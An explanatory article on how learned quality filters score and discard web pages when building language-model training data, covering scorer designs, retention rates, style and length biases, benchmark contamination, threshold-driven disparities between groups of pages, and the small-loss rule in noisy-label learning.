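# What Learned Quality Filters Remove from AI Training Data

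## What is a learned quality filter?

A learned quality filter is a small trained model that scores every document in a collection, together with a rule that keeps or drops documents based on their scores. Developers of large language models use these filters to choose training text. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens, and most of that text comes from the web. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages started in 2007. The archive is too large for people to sort by hand, and it mixes encyclopedia articles, court rulings and recipes with spam, cookie notices, keyword lists written for search engines, and repeated copies of press releases.

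The scorer is the model that assigns the scores, and the threshold is the score below which documents are removed. The pool is the unfiltered collection, and the retention rate is the share of it that is kept. "Quality" has a narrow meaning here. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document will be for pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, and treats that prediction as a proxy for later benchmark results. A low score means, roughly, that a page looks unlike the pages the developers chose as good examples, not that it is wrong or badly written. This is true of spam, but it may also be true of a page written in a minority dialect or on a subject that few other people write about. Researchers have only begun to test how often filters discard such pages and whether losing them makes models worse.

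### From crawl to training set

A beekeeping forum thread in which a dozen hobbyists argue about mites can illustrate the route. The settings below come from *The FineWeb Datasets*, in which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) document each stage of a pipeline they built at the AI company Hugging Face.

Common Crawl's software fetches the thread and stores its HTML in one of the archive's periodic snapshots. An extraction program then strips away menus and advertisements and leaves the posts. Common Crawl also offers extracted text, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text left in it, and their test models did better when trained on text the researchers had extracted themselves. The pipeline then removes pages from a blocklist of adult sites and checks the language of the rest. A classifier built with fastText, a library for fast text classification, estimates how likely each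 page is to be in English, and the pipeline drops pages that score below 0.65.

The next step applies hand-written rules. Some catch pages that repeat themselves, and others check how the text is laid out. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. A forum thread full of one-line replies and quoted posts could fail any of these rules even if it contains no spam. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score of small test models by about 1%. Penedo and colleagues rejected a stricter punctuation rule from an older dataset because it alone removed around 30% of tokens.

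Between the two batches of rules, the pipeline removes near-copies. It cuts each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. Two documents that share a fraction *s* of their sequences match with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% when *s* is 0.75 and 98.8% when it is 0.85. If another site has mirrored the beekeeping thread, the pipeline keeps one copy, chosen at random, in that snapshot.

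These rules check only surface features. As *CuraWeb* (2026) explains, they cannot reliably catch an incoherent story or an argument that contradicts itself, and loosening them to preserve variety lets more bad pages through. That is the usual reason for running a learned scorer after the rules. CuraWeb's scorer grades each page on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and a page that falls short on any of the four is removed. This step cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. It is also the last filter the beekeepers' thread has to pass. The scorer gives the thread a score, and the thread is kept only if that score meets the threshold.

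### Four kinds of scorer

The best-known early filter is the one OpenAI built for GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It scored pages with a logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each feature of the text (here, hashed word counts) and turns the sum into a probability. Its good training examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, which consists of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma (upvote points). A small set of trusted texts like this is called a reference corpus. The bad examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages, which nobody had judged to be bad and some of which must have been excellent.

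GPT-3's filter used a random threshold for each document. It drew a number from a Pareto distribution with parameter α = 9 and kept a document with score *s* if the number exceeded 1 − *s*. With the software function OpenAI used, the document's chance of being kept was (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. That chance was 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5, and about 0.2% for 0. OpenAI chose this rule to keep mostly high-scoring documents while still including some that were unlike the reference corpus.

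A second way to score pages is by perplexity, which requires no examples of bad text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained a separate 5-gram model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. These models predict each token from the previous four, using stored counts rather than a neural network. A page that reads like Wikipedia gets a low perplexity. Because Wikipedias differ greatly in size, the team set separate thresholds for each language, chosen to split its pages into equal thirds called head, middle and tail.

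Some evidence suggests that the ranking tracks usefulness. Word representations trained on the English head scored 77.9% on a standard set of analogies, against 62.0% for the tail. But Wenzek and colleagues also found valid text in the tail with a vocabulary far from Wikipedia's, including blog comments that resemble speech and specialised forums with their own jargon. The beekeepers' text would probably have been there too. For that reason, the team removed nothing by score and left the choice to users. Some later datasets built with the same tools, such as CC-100, kept only low-perplexity text.

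DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a public benchmark for methods of selecting training data, and its filtered dataset has become a standard point of comparison. DCLM scores documents with a shallow, two-class fastText classifier. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written by language models, and the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive, from which DCLM took questions with their highest-voted answers. The bad examples are random web pages that have already passed the hand-written rules. A page therefore scores higher the more it resembles a helpful reply to a question, rather than an encyclopedia article. DCLM keeps the top-scoring tenth of documents. The Allen Institute for AI used the same two sources for the scorer behind *Olmo 3* (2025)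 and added two collections of chatbot conversations.

FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues released alongside FineWeb, relies on an educational-value classifier, a small model trained to copy a large model's ratings. The large model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rated 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5 by adding up points. A page gets its first point for some basic information relevant to education, a third if it is coherent and suits school use, and a fifth only if it is outstanding teaching material "devoid of any non-educational or complex content". The instructions named primary and grade school because the team did not want the model to favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. The mite argument might get one or two points on this scale.

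Running a 70-billion-parameter model over all of FineWeb would have cost far too much, so the team took an existing embedding model of roughly 110 million parameters, which converts a text into a list of numbers, and fitted a linear regression on top of it to predict Llama's ratings. They trained the regression on 410,000 of the rated pages and held back 50,000 to test it. With a threshold of 3, the small model's F1 score, which accounts for both wrong inclusions and misses, was 82%. This score measures agreement with Llama, whose ratings the team treated as correct. Scoring all of FineWeb then took 6,000 hours of H100 processor time.

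The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu scorers often select text from different websites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) ran both on one snapshot and compared the 1,000 web domains that each selected from most. Only 368 domains were on both lists, which is why some developers combine several scorers.

### How much text survives

Retention rates are hard to compare across these recipes because each team measures against a different starting point. OpenAI reported that GPT-3's filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, but gave no separate rate for the scorer. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset whose developers rebuilt the same kind of filter, reports retention rates of 6.0% at GPT-3's setting of α = 9 and 23.9% at the milder α = 3. They chose the milder setting to get a dataset of the size they needed.

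| Filter | What survives | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-style scorer, rebuilt for *The Pile* | 6.0% at α = 9 | Common Crawl text before the scorer |
| CCNet | All of it, or a third if the user keeps only the head | Deduplicated pages in one language |
| DCLM | 10% of documents | Pages left after rules and deduplication |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 of 15 trillion tokens, or 8.7% | FineWeb, after rules and deduplication |

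*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) ran several filters over one random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, as part of an experiment on whether filtering still helps when computing power is plentiful. English identification alone left 28.2% of the tokens. The full set of rules that DCLM borrowed from RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset, includes the English filter and left 13%. The complete DCLM pipeline left 2.1%.

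Most of the removed text is therefore cut before a learned quality filter scores it, and filtering by language makes the largest single cut. Deduplication and the learned filter still removed about 84% of the tokens that had passed the rules, though the figures do not separate the two.

Other developers remove less in the final step. Olmo 3's pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents. Rules and language identification reduced them to 38.8 billion, and deduplication reduced those to 9.7 billion. A scorer then sorted the remaining documents into 20 quality tiers within each of 24 topics. The developers discarded the bottom 40% of each topic and repeated the best text up to seven times, so a page's score determined whether it appeared in the training data and how often.

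### Why developers filter

Training on each token takes computing time. A developer with only enough computing time to train on part of the pool has to choose which part, and a random sample would contain a lot of junk. By 2023 there was good evidence that cleaning the data made a large difference. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reported that models trained only on filtered and deduplicated web pages could match the GPT-3 series, whose training mix had included books and Wikipedia. Until then, many developers had assumed that a good model needed such hand-picked sources.

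FineWeb-Edu provided evidence for the learned scorer in particular. Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, identical except for the data. Moving from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The FineWeb-Edu model also needed much less data. It reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion. However, the models were small, and a filter that selects schoolroom text ought to raise scores on schoolroom tests. Penedo and colleagues set the threshold at 3 partly because it gave the best trade-off with other benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense.

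The practice continued after those early models. In November 2026 the company Reflection released Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names rigorous data curation and controlled scaling as the foundation of the model's efficiency, and it covers the curation of web pages, code, and scientific text and PDFs separately. The pipelines behind *Olmo 3* (December 2025) and *CuraWeb* (July 2026) both include a learned scorer.

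### Why the removal is silent

People outside the developer's team usually can't inspect what a filter removed. Penedo and colleagues describe data curation as a closely guarded trade secret, and note that many models with public weights have unpublished, barely documented training data. OpenAI never released GPT-3's dataset or its scorer, so *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) had to build a substitute to study that kind of filter. Some open datasets are exceptions. RedPajama v2 offers 84 Common Crawl snapshots unfiltered, with quality scores attached as labels, so users can apply a threshold and see which pages it keeps and which it removes. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are both public, so anyone can compare them to see which pages the educational scorer removed. Neither includes the pages that FineWeb's earlier rules removed.

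Even someone who has the discarded pages can't see why the filter rejected each one. Llama had to justify each of its ratings in up to 100 words, but the small model that copied those ratings and decided what went into FineWeb-Edu outputs only a number. A page with a score of 2 might be an advertisement, a poem or a proof too advanced for grade school.

Benchmark averages also hide the loss, because they pool many questions and leave out most kinds of text. FineWeb-Edu raised the average over Penedo and colleagues' benchmarks by about 2%. The same team also measured how well their models predicted text from particular sources, with mixed results. On the African American part of a Twitter dataset, perplexity rose from 247 for the FineWeb model to 575 for the FineWeb-Edu model. On the white part, it rose from 99 to 192. Both groups' tweets were therefore harder for the FineWeb-Edu model to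 predict, and perplexity rose by a somewhat larger factor for the African American tweets.

The surest way to find a filter's mistakes is to train a model on the pages it removed, but few teams do this. Penedo and colleagues tried it once, on a snapshot from 2013, after aggressive deduplication had removed 90% of the data without raising their benchmark scores. A model trained on the removed pages beat one trained on the kept pages, which contained more advertisements and keyword lists. Deduplication caused that mistake, but a bad quality scorer could go unnoticed in the same way.

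*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a learned quality filter that had been rejecting valuable text. The team developing the language model trained two scorers on the same labels, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They were about equally good by the usual classification measures, but they ranked documents quite differently, and the smaller one was rejecting the valuable text. Adding pages that the larger scorer had rated above 0.8 improved benchmark results more consistently than any other addition. The team also checked useful factual pages found among the top five search results. Of these, 35% had survived selection, 41% had never been in the raw collection, and the pipeline had discarded the other 24%.

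## What does a quality score measure?

The AliceAI team trained two scorers on the same labels and got two different rankings, so a score can't simply measure how good a page is. Some scorers, such as GPT-3's and DCLM's, are trained to distinguish a reference corpus from the pool. For these, a short derivation shows what the score measures.

### The score of an ideal classifier

Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of documents from the reference corpus and the pool, and trains a classifier to guess where each one came from. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of drawing a text x from the reference corpus, and p_LQ(x) the probability of drawing it from the pool. The subscripts stand for high and low quality. The best possible classifier would score each text by the probability that it came from the reference corpus. By Bayes' rule, that probability is ½p_HQ(x) divided by ½p_HQ(x) + ½p_LQ(x).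 The halves cancel, which leaves:

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Dividing the numerator and denominator of s by p_LQ(x) gives s = r / (r + 1), where r = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x). Since s increases with r, ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by r. Unequal numbers of high-quality and low-quality training examples would multiply r by a constant, which wouldn't change the order.

A page can therefore score well because it resembles the reference corpus or because it differs from the pool. The invented figures below assume a scorer that can tell apart only three kinds of page.

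| Kind of page | Share of reference corpus | Share of pool | Ratio r | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Worked proofs | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Beekeeping forum posts | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.17 |

The proofs score higher than the biographies, even though biographies are 20 times as common in the reference corpus. Being rare in the pool doesn't lower a page's score here, since the proofs are the rarest kind of page in the pool and score highest. The beekeepers' posts score low because they are even rarer in the reference corpus than in the pool.

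The derivation doesn't apply to CCNet's perplexity models, which don't account for how common a text is in the pool, or to FineWeb-Edu's educational-value classifier, which doesn't compare two collections.

A filter can in principle rank pages correctly even when its bad examples are the whole pool, excellent pages included. Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled learning, and *Meta-learning for Positive-unlabeled Classification* (2024) explains the reasoning. Suppose a fraction π of the pool is good and the reference corpus is a fair sample of those good pages. Let r be how likely a page is under the reference corpus divided by how likely it is under the pool. The probability that a pool page is good is then π times r, so ranking by r puts the pages most likely to be good at the top.

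The assumption of a fair sample is weak, because neither Wikipedia nor a collection of chatbot answers is a random draw from all the good writing on the web. If the reference corpus contains no oral histories, for example, r is close to zero for every oral history in the pool, however good it is. A real scorer adds its own errors, because it works from a compressed version of each page and has to extrapolate to pages unlike any in its training set.

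### Better benchmark scores, worse imitation

Developers often describe this kind of filter as a way to get more text like the reference corpus. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested that description in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, using RedPajama-V2 as the pool. They used an embedding model to turn each document into 384 numbers, then trained a logistic regression on those numbers to separate reference documents from pool documents. They kept the top-scoring fraction of the pool, trained a language model with 350 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens of it, and repeated this for a range of fractions. Each fraction contained enough text that no model needed to train on a document twice.

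The team compared five reference corpora drawn from six datasets. OpenOrca and OpenHermes contain text written by GPT models, ELI5 contains Reddit explanations, KnowledgePile contains scientific blogs and papers, openwebmath contains mathematical web pages, and ARC-Easy contains the easier part of the ARC science questions. The team merged OpenHermes and ELI5 into one corpus, much as DCLM does.

Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, which was both the main test and one of the five reference corpora. With openwebmath as the reference, however, accuracy dipped when the filter kept the smallest fractions of the pool, perhaps because the surviving pages were too specialised. The researchers also measured each model's loss on the reference corpus, meaning how badly it predicted that text. If the filter were collecting more text like the reference corpus, this loss should have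 fallen as the filter tightened. For four of the five corpora, it fell and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, some models trained on strictly filtered data predicted the reference corpus worse than a model trained on the whole pool. Loss and accuracy improved together only when ARC-Easy was the reference.

The likelihood ratio explains the U shape. In the invented table, a threshold of r = 5 keeps the proofs and drops the biographies, which make up a fifth of the reference corpus. A model trained on the remaining text gets little training in predicting biographies.

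The same holds in general. Let τ be the threshold on the ratio. The filtered set has density p_LQ(x) / Z above τ, where the constant Z makes the total equal one, and density zero below τ. Since p_LQ(x) equals p_HQ(x) / r(x), the density above τ is also p_HQ(x) / (Z × r(x)). The filtered set is thus a reweighted version of the reference corpus in which everything below τ has zero weight, so the filter rejects part of the text that the developers chose as their model of quality.

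For a model of unlimited capacity, loss on the reference corpus equals the entropy of the corpus plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corpus and the filtered set. Filtering can't change the entropy, but the divergence becomes very large when the filter removes a kind of text that the corpus contains. Real models have limited capacity, so the formula is only a guide to the experimental results.

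To check the explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues scored the documents in KnowledgePile itself and split them by score into ten equal bands. As the filter tightened, loss fell steadily on the highest band and rose sharply on the lowest. Averaging the ten bands reproduced the U-shaped curve.

Nait Saada and colleagues argue that the rejected part of the reference corpus is probably worse text, because reference documents that resemble a noisy pool are likely to be noisy themselves. As evidence, they report fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters on all of KnowledgePile and, separately, on its top-scoring tenth, using the same number of tokens each time. Only the top tenth improved results on ARC-Easy. But ARC-Easy is a set of science questions, so this measures how well the text suits that task. A document in the lowest band could still be careful, accurate writing in a style common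 on the web.

The team also tried CRISP, a form of importance sampling that does imitate the reference corpus. It groups documents into clusters and samples from the pool so that each cluster has the same share as in the reference corpus. With OpenOrca as the reference, models trained on CRISP's selection predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the filter's selection, but scored lower on ARC-Easy. With ARC-Easy as the reference, closer imitation did improve the ARC-Easy score, as expected when the reference is also the test.

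The paper's framing changed between versions. The October 2025 abstract ends by challenging the view that the filter captures "a meaningful notion of data quality". The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, retitled *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, drops that sentence from its abstract. The new abstract presents the study as an account of why filtering works and adds that training on filtered pages can beat training on the reference corpus itself, even when that corpus is large enough to train on. The lay summary keeps more of the original criticism, saying that filters may not measure quality as directly as people assume.

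Both framings fit the results, but "removing noise" is too generous a description of a strict filter. A filter that keeps a few per cent of the pool also removes text that resembles parts of its reference corpus, and the researchers would need to show that all of that text is noise before calling it noise.

### Does the score put pages in order of quality?

The October 2025 version proposed a test for whether a ranking measures quality. If one dataset is really cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean one should do well even on the dirty one, because clean examples make the language easier to learn. Nait Saada and colleagues call this data conditioning. Dataset A is better conditioned than dataset B if a model trained on A has a loss on B no higher than that of a model trained for equally long on B. With perfect training, the model trained on A could at best tie, because training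 on B would give the lowest possible loss on B. Real training is imperfect, so the model trained on A can do better.

The researchers first controlled quality directly by shuffling the tokens in a chosen share of RedPajama-V2 documents, from none to all. Models trained on less-shuffled collections mostly did better on more-shuffled collections than models trained on the more-shuffled data itself, so the datasets ranked roughly as expected. Scaling laws fitted to models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters suggested that this pattern depended only mildly on model size.

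The filter's scores produced no such order. When the team divided the pool into separate score bands, using OpenOrca as the reference corpus, the bands with average scores were better conditioned than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%. A model trained on average-scoring pages could therefore predict the top-scoring pages better than a model trained on the top-scoring pages. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse.

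Data conditioning is a demanding definition, and the researchers chose it themselves. Shuffling tokens also creates a much cruder difference than the one between a good essay and a dull one, so success on shuffled text doesn't prove an ability to detect ordinary differences in quality. Still, the result is evidence against reading the score as a single scale from bad to good.

Comparisons with more direct judgements of quality support the same conclusion. Before building its own scorer, the company Reflection tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu scorers on a small set of pages that its staff had picked to expose mistakes, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the results as AUC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random good page above a random bad one. DCLM's scorer reached 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's reached 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

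The staff had chosen those pages to be difficult, but the results on ordinary web pages weren't much better. DCLM predicted the keep-or-drop decisions of Reflection's large-model judge on ordinary pages with an AUC of 0.60, and FineWeb-Edu with an AUC of 0.66. On about 100 pages that a judge model had ranked in pairwise comparisons, DCLM's ranking correlated with the judge's at only 0.02, compared with 0.37 for FineWeb-Edu. Reflection's own scorer did far better on all three tests, which is unsurprising because it was trained on labels from a similar judge.

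Reflection warns that agreement with human judgement doesn't necessarily predict how useful text is for training, so it also ran training experiments. When its own scorer sorted the English pages into tiers, training was on average 1.35 times as compute-efficient as with DCLM's scorer, measured by how well the models predicted general web text. Here, the scorer that agreed better with the judge also picked more useful text. But DCLM's filter has a strong record on benchmarks despite agreeing so little with the judge, which suggests some of its success comes from something other than recognising good pages.

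### Length, style and exam questions

A scorer can accidentally learn to favor documents of a certain length. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than RedPajama's, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a scorer trained to separate the two gave higher scores to short pages. Selecting OpenOrca documents by length didn't remove this bias. It disappeared only when the team also matched the lengths of the RedPajama examples to those of the OpenOrca documents. A scorer that used KnowledgePile as its reference didn't have the bias, so the choice of reference corpus can introduce an unintended preference.

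Writing style has a similar effect on educational-value classifiers. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a large model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's scorer and two similar ones from Nvidia.

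All three scorers gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. FineWeb-Edu's mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on its scale of 0 to 5, and the two Nvidia scorers' means rose from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. A review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 after Qwen replaced "I" with "the user" and added a heading. A blog post inviting readers to answer a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a lesson plan on binary code, which was already 4.17, hardly changed.

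Neither the tea review nor the haiku reached FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3, but many other pages did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz say in their abstract that FineWeb-Edu's scorer would reverse its decision on about 7% of pages, but the body of the paper gives 6%, for pages that originally scored 2 or lower. One of the Nvidia scorers let through just over 7% of such pages, and the other 5%. All of these figures are large for a filter that keeps less than a tenth of the text it scores.

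A page's subject also affects its score. The researchers sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject domains and scored 20,000 from each. Science was among the highest-scoring domains, and at a threshold of 3 or 4 the filter would over-represent some subjects. An educational filter should favour science to some extent. A preference for certain subjects can't explain the effect of rewriting, though, because the Wikipedia-style versions scored higher on average than the originals in all 26 domains.

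Some of the bias may come from the large model that supplies the ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students on a master's course in language processing to rate 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, with three students per page. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a close relative of the model that rated pages for FineWeb-Edu. The gap could be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

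The rewriting experiment is good evidence that style affects the score, but it doesn't show that style is all the scorer measures. FineWeb-Edu's instructions explicitly reward coherent organisation and clear writing, so a tidied page may deserve a slightly higher rating. Qwen may also have altered some content despite its instructions; in the binary-code example, it added a closing line recommending the resource to educators. The researchers didn't train any language models, so the study doesn't show whether the rewritten pages that crossed the threshold would have been good training text.

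DCLM's scorer gives high scores to pages that look like exam questions with answers. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a French–English model family, hid 35 benchmark items, each with its solution, among 99,965 ordinary web pages and ranked them all with four scorers. DCLM's put every item from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high. Gaperon's own scorer, trained on ratings of general qualities such as accuracy and grammar, didn't raise their ranks much. DCLM's scorer probably favors such pages because its training data included question-and-answer texts.

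This makes benchmark gains weaker evidence that a score measures quality. If a benchmark question has leaked onto the web and a filter that keeps only the top 5% of pages keeps the leaked copy, the question becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM's filtered dataset and found contamination in 32.3% of ARC-Easy's entries and 27.7% of MMLU's. An unfiltered crawl from January 2025 contained less benchmark text for most of the benchmarks examined. However, the DCLM dataset is also larger and draws on a decade of crawls, so filtering may not fully explain the difference. Even without leaks, practice with the question-and-answer format could raise a model's benchmark score.

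### How a threshold magnifies a small gap

Preferences like these may shift a score only slightly. But rewriting raised FineWeb-Edu's mean score by just 0.30, and that moved thousands of pages over the threshold. Similarly, if a group of pages scores slightly lower than the rest for any reason, many of them can fall below the threshold.

In a hypothetical case, the scores of majority and minority pages follow normal distributions with the same spread, but the minority's mean is half a standard deviation lower. The two groups overlap heavily, and about 31% of minority pages score above the majority's mean. The developer sets a threshold that keeps a chosen share of majority pages and applies it to both groups.

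| Majority pages kept | Minority pages kept | Majority rate ÷ minority rate | Minority share of kept pages, if 10% of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 | 6.4% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 | 4.0% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 4.2 | 2.5% |

To keep 10% of the majority, for example, the threshold must be 1.28 standard deviations above the majority's mean. That is 1.78 above the minority's mean, and only 3.7% of a normal distribution lies that far above its mean. The gap between the groups is the same in every row, but the ratio grows because the density of a normal distribution falls by a larger proportion with each step away from the mean. As the threshold rises, the same half-deviation gap therefore removes a larger share of the minority's remaining pages.

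At the strictest setting, a majority page is 4.2 times as likely as a minority page to survive the filter. This difference is hard to see in the removal rates, which are 99% for majority pages and 99.76% for minority pages.

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derived the general rule while studying how public agencies ration scarce services. For two normal groups with a gap Δ, the logarithm of the ratio grows roughly as t × ρ × Δ, where t is the threshold and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how faithfully the score reflects the underlying quantity. Their simulation of 20,000 people used the same gap as the table, half a standard deviation, and the disparity rose as selection became stricter and as ρ increased. A noisier score lets in more of the lower-scoring group by chance, so making the score more precise can widen the disparity. If noise halved the gap in the invented case to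 a quarter of a standard deviation, the ratio in the last row would fall from 4.2 to 2.0. GPT-3's random thresholds added such noise, letting in a few low-scoring pages.

The size of the effect depends on how the scores are distributed. If they thinned out exponentially at the top, the ratio would settle at a constant instead of growing. The half-deviation gap is also made up, and only audits of real filters can show how far a particular group of writers scores below the rest.

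A gap in scores between two groups doesn't show whether the scorer is unfair to one of them or has detected a real difference in usefulness. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes a way to investigate, based on the economist Gary Becker's outcome test. Suppose a scorer adds b points to one group's scores and subtracts b from the other's. Members of the penalised group need an unbiased score 2b higher than members of the favoured group to pass. If the groups are equally good on average, penalised members who only just pass will be better than favoured members who only just pass by 2b × λ, where λ is the share of the variation in unbiased scores that comes from true quality rather than noise. In one worked case, the typical candidate had a 5% chance of success and the top 10% passed. Those who passed from the penalised group had an average chance of success of 34%, against 18% for those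 from the favoured group.

An equivalent test for a training filter would compare how much a model learns per token from each group's surviving pages. If the model learned more from the minority's pages, the filter might have applied a higher standard to that group. The comparison works best for pages just above the threshold, because averages over all surviving pages can mislead. Even there, a real difference in average usefulness between the groups can produce a gap when the scorer is unbiased.

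## Can a scorer tell a rare example from a wrong one?

A page can score low because it is useless or because few other pages resemble it. Researchers who study noisy labels face a similar problem. They train image classifiers on photographs with labels such as "dog" or "truck" and try to find the labels that are wrong. They often add the errors themselves, so they can count how many correctly labeled photographs a method discards.

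### The small-loss rule

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. Its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the dataset's label, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of 0.11, and 0.05 means a loss of 3.0. The small-loss rule treats low-loss examples as correctly labelled and excludes the rest from training.

The rule works because networks fit common patterns first and memorise exceptions later. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains this through gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction in which to change the network's parameters to reduce the loss on that example. Correctly labelled photographs of dogs look alike, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up, while randomly mislabelled photographs have too little in common for their gradients to reinforce one another.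 Once the network has fitted the correct examples, their gradients shrink and the wrong labels begin to dominate training. By the same reasoning, a correctly labelled but unusual photograph should keep a high loss for a long time, because few other images reinforce its gradient.

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, proved that the rule works under certain conditions. Suppose the chance of each error depends only on the true class, and let T_ij be the probability that an example of class i carries label j. An ideal network would output these probabilities. Its loss would be −log T_jj on a correct example labelled j, and −log T_ij on an example of class i wrongly labelled j. The correct example has the lower loss if T_jj is larger than T_ij, for instance if a dog is more likely than a cat to carry the label "dog".

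This guarantee covers only comparisons between examples with the same label. It also requires the network's outputs to be close to the ideal ones. Gui and colleagues note that with finite data, this usually holds for only some of the examples. Rare examples are likely to be among the exceptions, because the network has seen few like them.

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 examples, 1,000 are mislabelled and 500 are correct but rare. The developer drops the 1,200 examples with the highest loss, and 900 of these are mislabelled. In the worst case, the other 300 are all from the rare group, which loses 60% of its examples.

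| Group | Before | Dropped | Share of group dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Correct but rare | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Correct and common | 8,500 | 0 | 0% |

Three quarters of the removed examples had wrong labels, and removing them cut the share of wrong labels in the data from 10% to 1.1%. The developer lost only 3.3% of the correct examples, but these made up 60% of the rare group. If the 300 mistaken removals had been spread evenly across all correct examples, the rare group would have lost about 17 examples instead of 300.

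Experiments with real images suggest that the case is plausible. In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) gave wrong labels to about 40% of the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and ranked 45,000 training images by loss. When they chose the errors at random in CIFAR-10, 91.5% of the 5,000 highest-loss images were mislabelled. When the errors depended on what each CIFAR-100 image looked like, the figure was 42.6%, barely better than picking images at random. These results may understate how well the small-loss rule works, because Yuan and colleagues trained for longer than its users normally do, which gives a network time to memorise wrong labels.

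Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, examined which images such methods keep. They took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and cut the digits 0 to 4 to 1% of their usual number, so that they made up about 1% of the images. They then added label errors. These digits made up only 0.01% to 0.15% of the examples that five existing methods selected. Xia and colleagues' own method, which gives rarely selected images an extra chance, raised the share to between 0.32% and 0.60%. That was still below the digits' share of the data, but at the lowest rate of label errors the method improved test accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points over the older methods.

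In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) report an extreme failure on images of skin lesions, where the most common diagnosis had 54 times as many images as the rarest. They replaced 40% of the labels with similar diagnoses, then trained two networks, each learning from the examples on which the other had low loss. The resulting classifier was 68% accurate overall but recognised none of the test images in three rare classes. The same method didn't fail this way on a more balanced set of blood-cell images, so the failure seems to have depended on the imbalance between classes.

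### Why a model may need its rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a mathematical argument that models often need the rare group to be accurate.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed in one kind of setting. Most subpopulations are rare, so some will appear exactly once in a dataset of n examples. If such a subpopulation has a true frequency of about 1/n, fitting its one example should help with later examples of the same kind and reduce the error rate by roughly 1/n. If the frequency is far lower, fitting the example gains almost nothing. A learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to fit the useless examples as well to benefit from the useful ones.

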